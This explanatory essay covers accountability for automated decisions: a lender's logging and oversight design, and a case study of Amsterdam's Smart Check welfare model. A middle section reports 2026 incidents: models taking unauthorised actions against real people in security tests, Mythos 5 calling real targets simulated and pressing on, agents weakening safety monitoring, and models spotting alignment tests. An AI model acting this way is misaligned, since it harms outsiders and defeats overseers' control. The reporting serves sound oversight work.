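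Definitions also differ on what the forum may punish. *Designing Accountable Systems* (Kacianka, 2021) compares Bovens's definition with one by the political scientist Staffan Lindberg, who separates punishing an actor for failing to give an account from punishing what the actor did. Lenders should face both kinds of penalty. If they could be penalised only for bad decisions, a lender that expected criticism would have a reason to get rid of the log.

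A lender can name the owners using RACI, a management scheme that Kacianka describes. For each task, it lists who does the work, who is accountable for it, whom they must consult beforehand and whom they must inform afterwards. Several people can share the work, but exactly one is accountable.

The stages can come from Cobbe and colleagues, who base their framework on English administrative law. Judges reviewing a public body's decision can look at how the body reached it, including steps taken long before. Cobbe and colleagues apply the same approach to automated decisions because problems often start outside the model, such as when an organisation uses it for the wrong purpose. For a lender, the result might look like this:

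| Stage | Accountable owner | What the owner must justify |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Head of lending | Using a model for these decisions at all |
| Training and testing | Head of modelling | The data, the tests and the known weaknesses |
| Release | Chief risk officer | The judgement that the test results were good enough |
| Individual decisions | Lending manager | The officers' workload, training and power to overrule |
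| Complaints and investigations | Head of appeals, outside the lending department | The corrections, and the changes that followed |

Buying the model from a supplier makes this harder. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's accounts of private contractors that could not or would not explain the failures of their systems for allocating welfare in some US states. The head of lending should therefore make sure the contract includes the right to records and tests before signing it.

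### What to log for each decision

The law already requires some automatic logging, and good training records help explain how a model learned. To find out who should answer for a particular refusal, the lender also needs a log of the decision. It should contain the inputs exactly as the model received them, the model version, the output, the pass mark, any explanation the officer saw, what the officer did and why, and how long the officer had the file open.

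Suppose an applicant scores 48 when the pass mark is 50, and an officer confirms the refusal. The applicant would receive the same letter in each of these cases, but a different person would have to answer for it:

| What the log shows | Who has to answer |
|---|---|
| The model received an income of €2,400, but the payslip says €4,200 | The lending manager, for how staff enter data |
| The previous model version would have given a score of 56 | The chief risk officer, for releasing the new version |
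| The pass mark rose from 45 to 50 last week | Whoever approved the change |
| The officer had the file open for nine seconds | The lending manager, unless the officer had enough time |

If the log omits the pass mark, investigators will probably blame the model for a decision that a committee made.

Kacianka proposes drawing a causal model to decide what to log. The designer lists everything that could affect the outcome and draws an arrow from each cause to its effect. Here, income and model version affect the score, and the score, pass mark and workload affect what the officer does. The designer need not log anything that has no path of arrows to the refusal. After a complaint, investigators can use the same diagram to ask what would have happened if one cause had been different. With the old pass mark of 45, this applicant would have passed, so the change in the pass mark was a cause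 of the refusal.

The log should record what the system did, since its actual settings may differ from the intended ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. The models should have had no internet access, but somebody had misconfigured the tests, so a log of the intended settings would have wrongly shown that the models were offline. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model could have got online. This search missed a set that also had internet access and contained the fourth case. Staff found that set only while gathering transcripts for METR, the non-profit evaluator. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

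### Stopping the system and hearing complaints

Somebody on duty should be able to suspend the model without asking the people whose sales targets depend on it. That person also needs a fallback, such as the previous version or manual decisions, or they will hesitate to stop it.

The lender can set some of the triggers in advance. If it normally refuses 20% of its 400 daily applications, for example, it might suspend the model whenever refusals exceed 100 in a day. If the applications are independent, chance alone would set this off once or twice a year, which seems tolerable. The trigger would catch a sudden fault, but not slow drift or unfairness to a small group, so the lender also needs regular checks by group.

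People with complaints often cannot tell whether the fault lies with the lender, a credit agency or a software supplier. The lender should accept every complaint about its decisions, find the source of the problem and add the result to the decision log. If officials uphold ten complaints about the same input, the head of modelling has reason to investigate that input.

### Overseers who take the blame without having control

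In 2018 an Uber test car in automated mode hit and killed a pedestrian in Arizona after its sensing system failed. An operator was on board to take over if necessary. Prosecutors charged the operator, who had been looking at a phone, but did not charge Uber. American crash investigators also criticised the company for supervising its operators poorly and for doing too little about people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works.

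The operator was at fault, but Uber had designed a job that people do badly. Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame as the front of a car absorbs an impact. Kacianka makes a similar point about "pilot error", which often results from a complicated interaction between pilots and equipment.

A loan officer can easily end up in the same position. Suppose an officer must approve 240 of the model's decisions in an eight-hour day, or one every two minutes, but needs ten minutes to check one properly. The officer can check only 48 files, a fifth of the total. If the model is wrong in 5% of cases, it makes 12 errors a day, and on average 2.4 of them will be in the checked files. An officer who spots 80% of those catches about two and lets ten through. The lending manager who set the workload should answer for most of those ten, even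 though the officer approved them all.

Matthias saw that supervision would often fail, because a machine may work too fast for its supervisor or use information the supervisor lacks. Adding a human approver to such a system mostly provides someone to blame. Before naming an overseer, the lender should confirm that the person has the time, information and authority to overrule the model, and won't be penalised for doing so. If the lender cannot provide these conditions, it should call the decision automated and make the chief risk officer answer for it.

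### When explanations shift the blame

Lima and colleagues argue that post-hoc explanations can make it harder to hold developers to account. We often blame people for acting on bad reasons. If a lender writes that "the model refused you because of your arrears", the model seems to have reasons of its own and becomes something to blame. The lender's sentence leaves out the people who chose the model, its data and the pass mark.

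Explanations can also shift blame to the applicant. A counterfactual such as "you would have been approved with €150 more income" suggests that the applicant could have controlled the result. Lima and colleagues call this impression false, since applicants have no say in how the model works and often cannot change what it measures. They worry that developers could deliberately use explanations to avoid regulation, and then blame the model or the applicant when something goes wrong.

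The evidence that explanations shift blame onto AI systems is indirect. Lima and colleagues cite experiments in which people blamed AI systems for harmful decisions, including one in which they blamed an AI that made bail decisions about as much as they blamed a human judge. They also cite evidence that people may see explainable systems as more capable and more intentional. But they did not test whether adding an explanation to a decision changes whom people blame. *Unveiling the Hidden Layer* provides some support, because it found that explanations could lead users to assign the AI more of the responsibility. A more direct test would give people the same loan refusal with and without an explanation, and ask them to divide 100 points of blame among the model, the lender, the developer and the applicant.

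The lender can reduce the risk by saying in its letters that it made the decision itself: "We refused your application. We use a model that counts arrears heavily, and our chief risk officer approved it. You can ask our appeals team to reconsider." The letter gives the same reason as before, but it also shows the applicant that people made the choices and how to challenge them. Lima and colleagues would go further, preferring models that people can read and binding rules that stop designers from escaping responsibility.

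An explanation of the model is still useful to a forum that can follow it up. A regulator who learns that the model weights arrears heavily can ask who decided that and what evidence they had. Without the power to ask, the regulator may get no further than the explanation.

### What investigators could and could not check in 2026

Several inquiries in 2026 dealt with behaviour that developers had neither intended nor predicted. In July, AI models took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during security tests at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models. The institute found 19 such actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, according to the company's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI found no resulting harm.

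AISI's *Incident Report* is fairly frank about the institute's own choices. The institute had given the models open internet access, turned off the developers' safety filters, and had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran. It had accepted the risk with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Some runs also had faulty instructions, which led the model to treat the task as impossible within the rules. General security monitoring eventually raised an alert, and staff stopped every run within about an hour. Nobody needed to understand the network to identify these failures. But they do not fully explain what happened, because the model also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions.

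In the worst case, Mythos 5 had described the real people it was targeting as simulated characters. If it had simply been mistaken, correcting the mistake should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested this by replaying the incident at AISI with a simulated internet:

1. They took a summary of the model's work from just before a key action and removed wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated.
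2. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real person with no part in the test.
3. They either let the model continue from there or asked it directly about the target.

With about four additions, the model more often than not answered that continuing would be harmful and outside its task. But when the researchers let it continue, it did so in every run, even with all 16 additions, so a simple mistake is a poor explanation. When the researchers also added a section telling the model not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs.

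That last result also matters for AISI's own responsibility, because the institute had not specifically told the models to avoid such actions. A clear instruction might have prevented much of the misbehaviour. The result is only suggestive, since the added section dealt with one situation and appeared partway through the task.

Järviniemi and colleagues had unusually good access, including the model's full written reasoning and the unedited transcripts, but no detailed information about its training. They suspect that training rewarded reasoning towards whatever conclusion let the model finish its task, but they call their evidence relatively indirect. Testing this properly would require the reward records and checkpoints, which Anthropic holds. They also could not verify that the written reasoning faithfully reflected how the model reached its decisions. Newer Anthropic models misbehaved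 less in related tests, but they more often recognised that someone was testing their alignment, so the researchers could not tell whether the models had really improved.

A developer can have all the training records and still not find the cause of an unexpected behaviour. In October, ABC News reported that OpenAI had disclosed cases in which its agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. OpenAI suggested that the agents may just have been too persistent, but said it had no satisfying explanation. It can still say who gave the agents the ability to change the monitoring, how long it took anyone to notice, and what the company has changed since. A forum should insist on those answers while research into the cause continues.

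External reviews of a company's safety claims depend heavily on what the company shows the reviewers. METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to conclude that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

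The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could judge its arguments but could not check them against the underlying data. Anthropic could also have vetoed or redacted the review, though it did neither. METR had better terms for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which appeared in November.

| Inquiry | What the examiners saw | Main limit |
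|---|---|---|
| AISI's replay | Full reasoning, unedited transcripts and the models themselves | No detailed information about training |
| METR, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | No underlying data, and Anthropic could veto publication |
| METR, November | A private version of the report and extensive non-public data | Anthropic could redact non-public information |

In the November review, METR had the right to tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the conclusions depended on the redacted material. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Other companies have also given such access. Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in the pilot assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

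SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and close social ties to the company, and Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September to give embedded outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks, but a bank cannot send its regulator away.

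In Bovens's terms, METR can question Anthropic and pass judgement, but it cannot impose consequences beyond bad publicity. Publicity still has some value, as METR has published criticism that was presumably unwelcome to Anthropic. But more access would not let METR delay a release or order a correction, which only a regulator or court could do.

A lender can give its auditor better terms than METR had in October. The auditor should choose which decisions to examine, rerun them on the exact model version, see the training records and interview the officers. The lender may remove personal data from the published report, but it should have no veto over the report and should not be able to end the audit early without the regulator's consent.

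## A full case: Amsterdam's welfare-screening model

Between 2019 and 2023 the city of Amsterdam developed Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. The city chose an interpretable model, tested it for bias, consulted welfare recipients and let journalists examine it. It still abandoned Smart Check after a pilot in which the model flagged too many people and seemed to have replaced one set of biases with another.

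### What the city built

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application and can pass it to investigators, who may request bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted to investigate fewer people, on better grounds and without bias against vulnerable groups, by having its Smart Check model take over the first screening.

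Amsterdam also hoped to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 residents from debt collection. People who receive too much welfare must repay it, and Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the aim as preventing such debts rather than catching as many fraudsters as possible.

The city had reason to be careful. Dutch authorities had used an algorithm to create risk profiles and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. Most of the parents were migrants or the children of migrants. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam had also once used a "Fraud Scorecard" that counted neighbourhood, education, parenthood and gender as risk factors.

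Smart Check's developers chose an explainable boosting machine, which gives each input a readable score and adds the scores together. The model used 15 inputs, including earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postal codes. The model sent any application that scored above 0.56 for investigation.

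An official then checked whether a flagged application needed investigating, a second official investigated it, and a third decided on the benefit. The city published the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry before the pilot. It describes these steps, the types of data, and the training staff received to avoid relying too much on the model.

### What welfare recipients objected to

In late 2021 the developers presented the plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups. In March 2022, after three meetings, the council advised the city to stop. According to the city's account on openresearch.amsterdam, the council considered inputs such as year of birth discriminatory, thought it disproportionate to process so much personal data to find a few irregularities, and complained of a lack of transparency and democratic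 control. In its letter, the council put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3%.

The developers responded to the first objection by removing age and cutting the number of inputs. They said they had taken more care with personal data, but better inputs could not address the council's main objection, that the city should not score applicants at all. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have approved and thought its members were too emotional about the benefit system. Calling them emotional seems unfair, since proportionality is a normal legal test and they had given a figure to support their view.

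### Fair by one measure, unfair by another

The city ran its first version of the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators then reviewed the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, gives the original model's error rates for people with and without Dutch citizenship. The figures below convert those rates to counts per 1,000 applicants in each group. A "sound" application is one that did not need investigating.

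| Per 1,000 applicants | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 346 | 530 |
| Wrongly flagged | 137 | 177 |
| Sound applications | 530 | 403 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of sound applications | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often than Dutch applicants. But a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake, so an official who looked only at flagged files would have concluded that the model treated Dutch applicants more harshly.

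The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it chose to equalise the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged. It rejected the share of flags that were wrong as too concerned with the model's efficiency. This argument is reasonable, but the chosen measure understates the disparity. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were 29% worse off than Dutch applicants. Only people with sound applications can be wrongly flagged, and among them the model flagged 43.9% of non-Dutch applicants against 25.9% of Dutch applicants, a rate 70% higher. The city's measure gives a smaller gap because it also counts unsound applications, which were more common in the non-Dutch group.

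A model cannot satisfy all the measures when the groups have different shares of sound applications. Suppose it flagged 30% of sound applications and 50% of unsound ones in both groups. Per 1,000 Dutch applicants, it would wrongly flag 159 people and rightly flag 235, so 40% of its flags would be mistakes. Per 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, it would wrongly flag 121 and rightly flag about 299. Only 29% of those flags would be mistakes, so by the city's measure the model would be biased against the Dutch.

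Lighthouse Reports goes too far when it argues that reducing one kind of bias must always increase another, because a more accurate model could narrow several gaps at once. But a model that catches some unsound applications and wrongly flags some sound ones cannot have both equal error rates and equally reliable flags across the two groups.

The law does not prescribe a fairness measure either. *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (Weerts, 2026), a study for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, explains that such measures can never replace a court's test for discrimination. Under Dutch law, a neutral-looking practice that particularly disadvantages a protected group is lawful only if it has a legitimate aim and uses suitable and necessary means. A city would struggle to show that a screening model was necessary if the model worked no better than caseworkers.

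All these figures also depend on what counts as a sound application. The model learned from 3,400 past investigations, and the city admitted that the labels were open to subjective interpretation. If investigators were quicker to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, the model would have learned to do the same, and some of its wrongful flags would appear in the table as correct.

### Reweighting the past

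The first model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The developers tried to correct only the bias by nationality. They did this by changing how much each past case counted in training. Here is a simple version with invented numbers:

| Past cases | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
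|---|---|---|---|
| Western, worth investigating | 300 | 1.16 | 348 |
| Western, not worth investigating | 300 | 0.84 | 252 |
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 280 | 0.83 | 232 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 120 | 1.40 | 168 |

Before weighting, 50% of the Western cases and 70% of the non-Western ones were worth investigating. After weighting, the share was 58% in both groups, so using other inputs as a stand-in for nationality improves the model's predictions less.

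This worked on the old applications, where the model now wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. In the city's internal tests, it was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the difference in how reliable flags were for the two groups grew substantially. Lighthouse Reports also found that the model had become less fair to full-time parents, whom it already wrongly flagged more often than others. The city had not checked for this because its bias analysis did not consider whether applicants had children.

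Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, objected more generally that equal averages can hide unequal treatment within a group. If the model wrongly flagged 14% of both Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, for example, the non-Dutch figure could still be an average of 8% for men and 20% for women. The developers could reweight by gender and nationality together, but the same problem might reappear among migrant women in certain districts, where there would soon be too few cases to measure error rates.

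### The live pilot

The pilot ran from June to August 2023 according to Lighthouse Reports, but began in April according to the city. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications, and its flags now led to real investigations.

The model's biases reversed. It was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Investigations increased, and their chance of finding a real problem barely changed from what caseworkers had achieved.

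The city gives a more favourable account of its final evaluation. It reports that the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Sources also differ on whether the city could compare the two methods. Pulitzer Center describes a caseworker reviewing the same applications as the model, but Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, leaving nothing to compare it with. Lighthouse Reports' account of the results deserves more weight because it published the aggregate figures and the code behind its analysis.

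The city may still have been right that the evidence of bias was inconclusive, because a pilot with 1,600 applicants could barely detect a gap that the city would have considered serious. Suppose half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the 800 men. If the rate for women were 22% higher, the model would wrongly flag about 98 of them. That is a difference of 18, with a 95% margin of error of plus or minus 25. If the model wrongly flagged twice as many men and women, the difference would be 35, with a margin of 33.

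The rise in investigations is easier to explain, because more than half the training cases were worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in ordinary practice. A model trained on such data will overestimate the risk for ordinary applicants. If half the training cases were positive, a score of 0.56 meant odds of 0.56 to 0.44, or 1.27. If only 7% of ordinary applications are worth investigating, multiplying those odds by 0.07/0.93 gives 0.096, or a chance of about 9%. To select people with at least a 56% chance, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94.

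This calculation is rough, because the share that caseworkers flag isn't the same as the share that should be flagged. But it is consistent with Lighthouse Reports' conclusion that the threshold was probably too low and that the city could easily have raised it. A higher threshold would not necessarily have removed the new biases, and nobody has established what caused them. The applicants may have differed from those of two years earlier, the reweighting may have overcorrected, or part of the reversal may have been chance.

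### What a readable model could not show

The city kept its promise of a readable model. Anyone with the code could see how each input affected the score, and the journalists could invent an applicant and see how the model would score them. Neither of these checks revealed in advance that the reversal would happen.

The plots of such a model show how it scores a given person, but not who will apply. Suppose that having three addresses on file pushes people over the threshold. This harms women more than men if women with sound applications are more likely than men with sound applications to have moved often, and only data about current applicants can show whether they are. The plots also did not show the mismatch between the training cases and ordinary applicants, though comparing the two percentages would have revealed it.

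Readers also had little knowledge to check the plots against. Nobody knows whether a fourth address makes a welfare application suspicious, whereas doctors know that asthma is dangerous. The most useful correction from outside was the removal of age as an input. It required only a list of the inputs, which the city could have published for an opaque model too.

### What disclosure made possible

Lighthouse Reports requested the code and documents for Smart Check in January 2023, and Amsterdam complied at once. Lighthouse had fought for over a year to obtain similar material elsewhere. Amsterdam's openness let outsiders confirm the city's findings and discover the bias against parents.

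Privacy law stopped the city from sharing individual applicants' records, so the journalists wrote their own tests, and the city ran them on the real data and returned only totals. The tests covered eight characteristics, including gender, citizenship and parenthood, for the training, pre-pilot and pilot data, before and after reweighting. In *The Limits of Ethical AI*, Lighthouse Reports says it knows of no earlier arrangement of this kind.

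The arrangement depended on trusting the city, which could have returned wrong or invented numbers. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign of this, and the results largely matched the city's internal reports. The totals also covered only one characteristic at a time, so they could not be used to answer de Zwart's question about combinations such as migrant women.

The city's records were a more serious problem. When the city reran parts of its analysis, it could not reproduce the original split between training and test data, and its figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its published bias report by more than rounding error. The overall findings stayed the same. But without the original split, a later investigator cannot be sure that the test data contained no training cases, on which a model usually performs better.

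The public register also gives the misleading impression that the city stopped using a successful model. The entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use since September 2023, but still states that it treats groups more equally than the existing process and assesses applications better than staff do.

### Who decided, and who answered

Amsterdam's audit office had urged the city's executive to make decisions about the fairness of algorithms itself. The executive agreed in October 2023 in Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), a letter about algorithms in general, and promised that high-risk algorithms would come to it for approval. By then, officials had already chosen the measure of fairness for Smart Check. The elected city council had heard of the project only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due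 to start. Elisabeth IJmker, a council member, felt that the council was "being informed" rather than asked.

De Koning and others wanted about another year of testing, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the council that he was ending the pilot because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. The council agreed in April 2024. The city estimates that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

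Testing in stages made this decision easier. A trial that affected nobody revealed the first model's bias, and the pilot revealed the second model's problems after 1,600 applications instead of several years of them. Even so, some people in the pilot went through investigations they would otherwise have avoided. If the model had first scored new applications without anyone acting on the results, the city would probably have noticed the excess flags without harming these people.

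Critics of Smart Check do not think better testing would have been enough. De Zwart told the journalists that the city had used every tool of responsible AI on "fundamentally a bad idea", and suggested an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. In June 2026 Amnesty International called for a ban on all risk profiling by public authorities (van Trigt, 2026). Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that reviews such systems, would allow profiling of welfare recipients under strict conditions.

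The caseworkers could not meet a standard of certainty about discrimination either. When the city tested its existing process, it found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the same pattern the model showed in the pilot. After stopping Smart Check, the city went back to that process. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, pointed out that this was also a decision. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare decisions, but by June 2025 it had postponed it several times.
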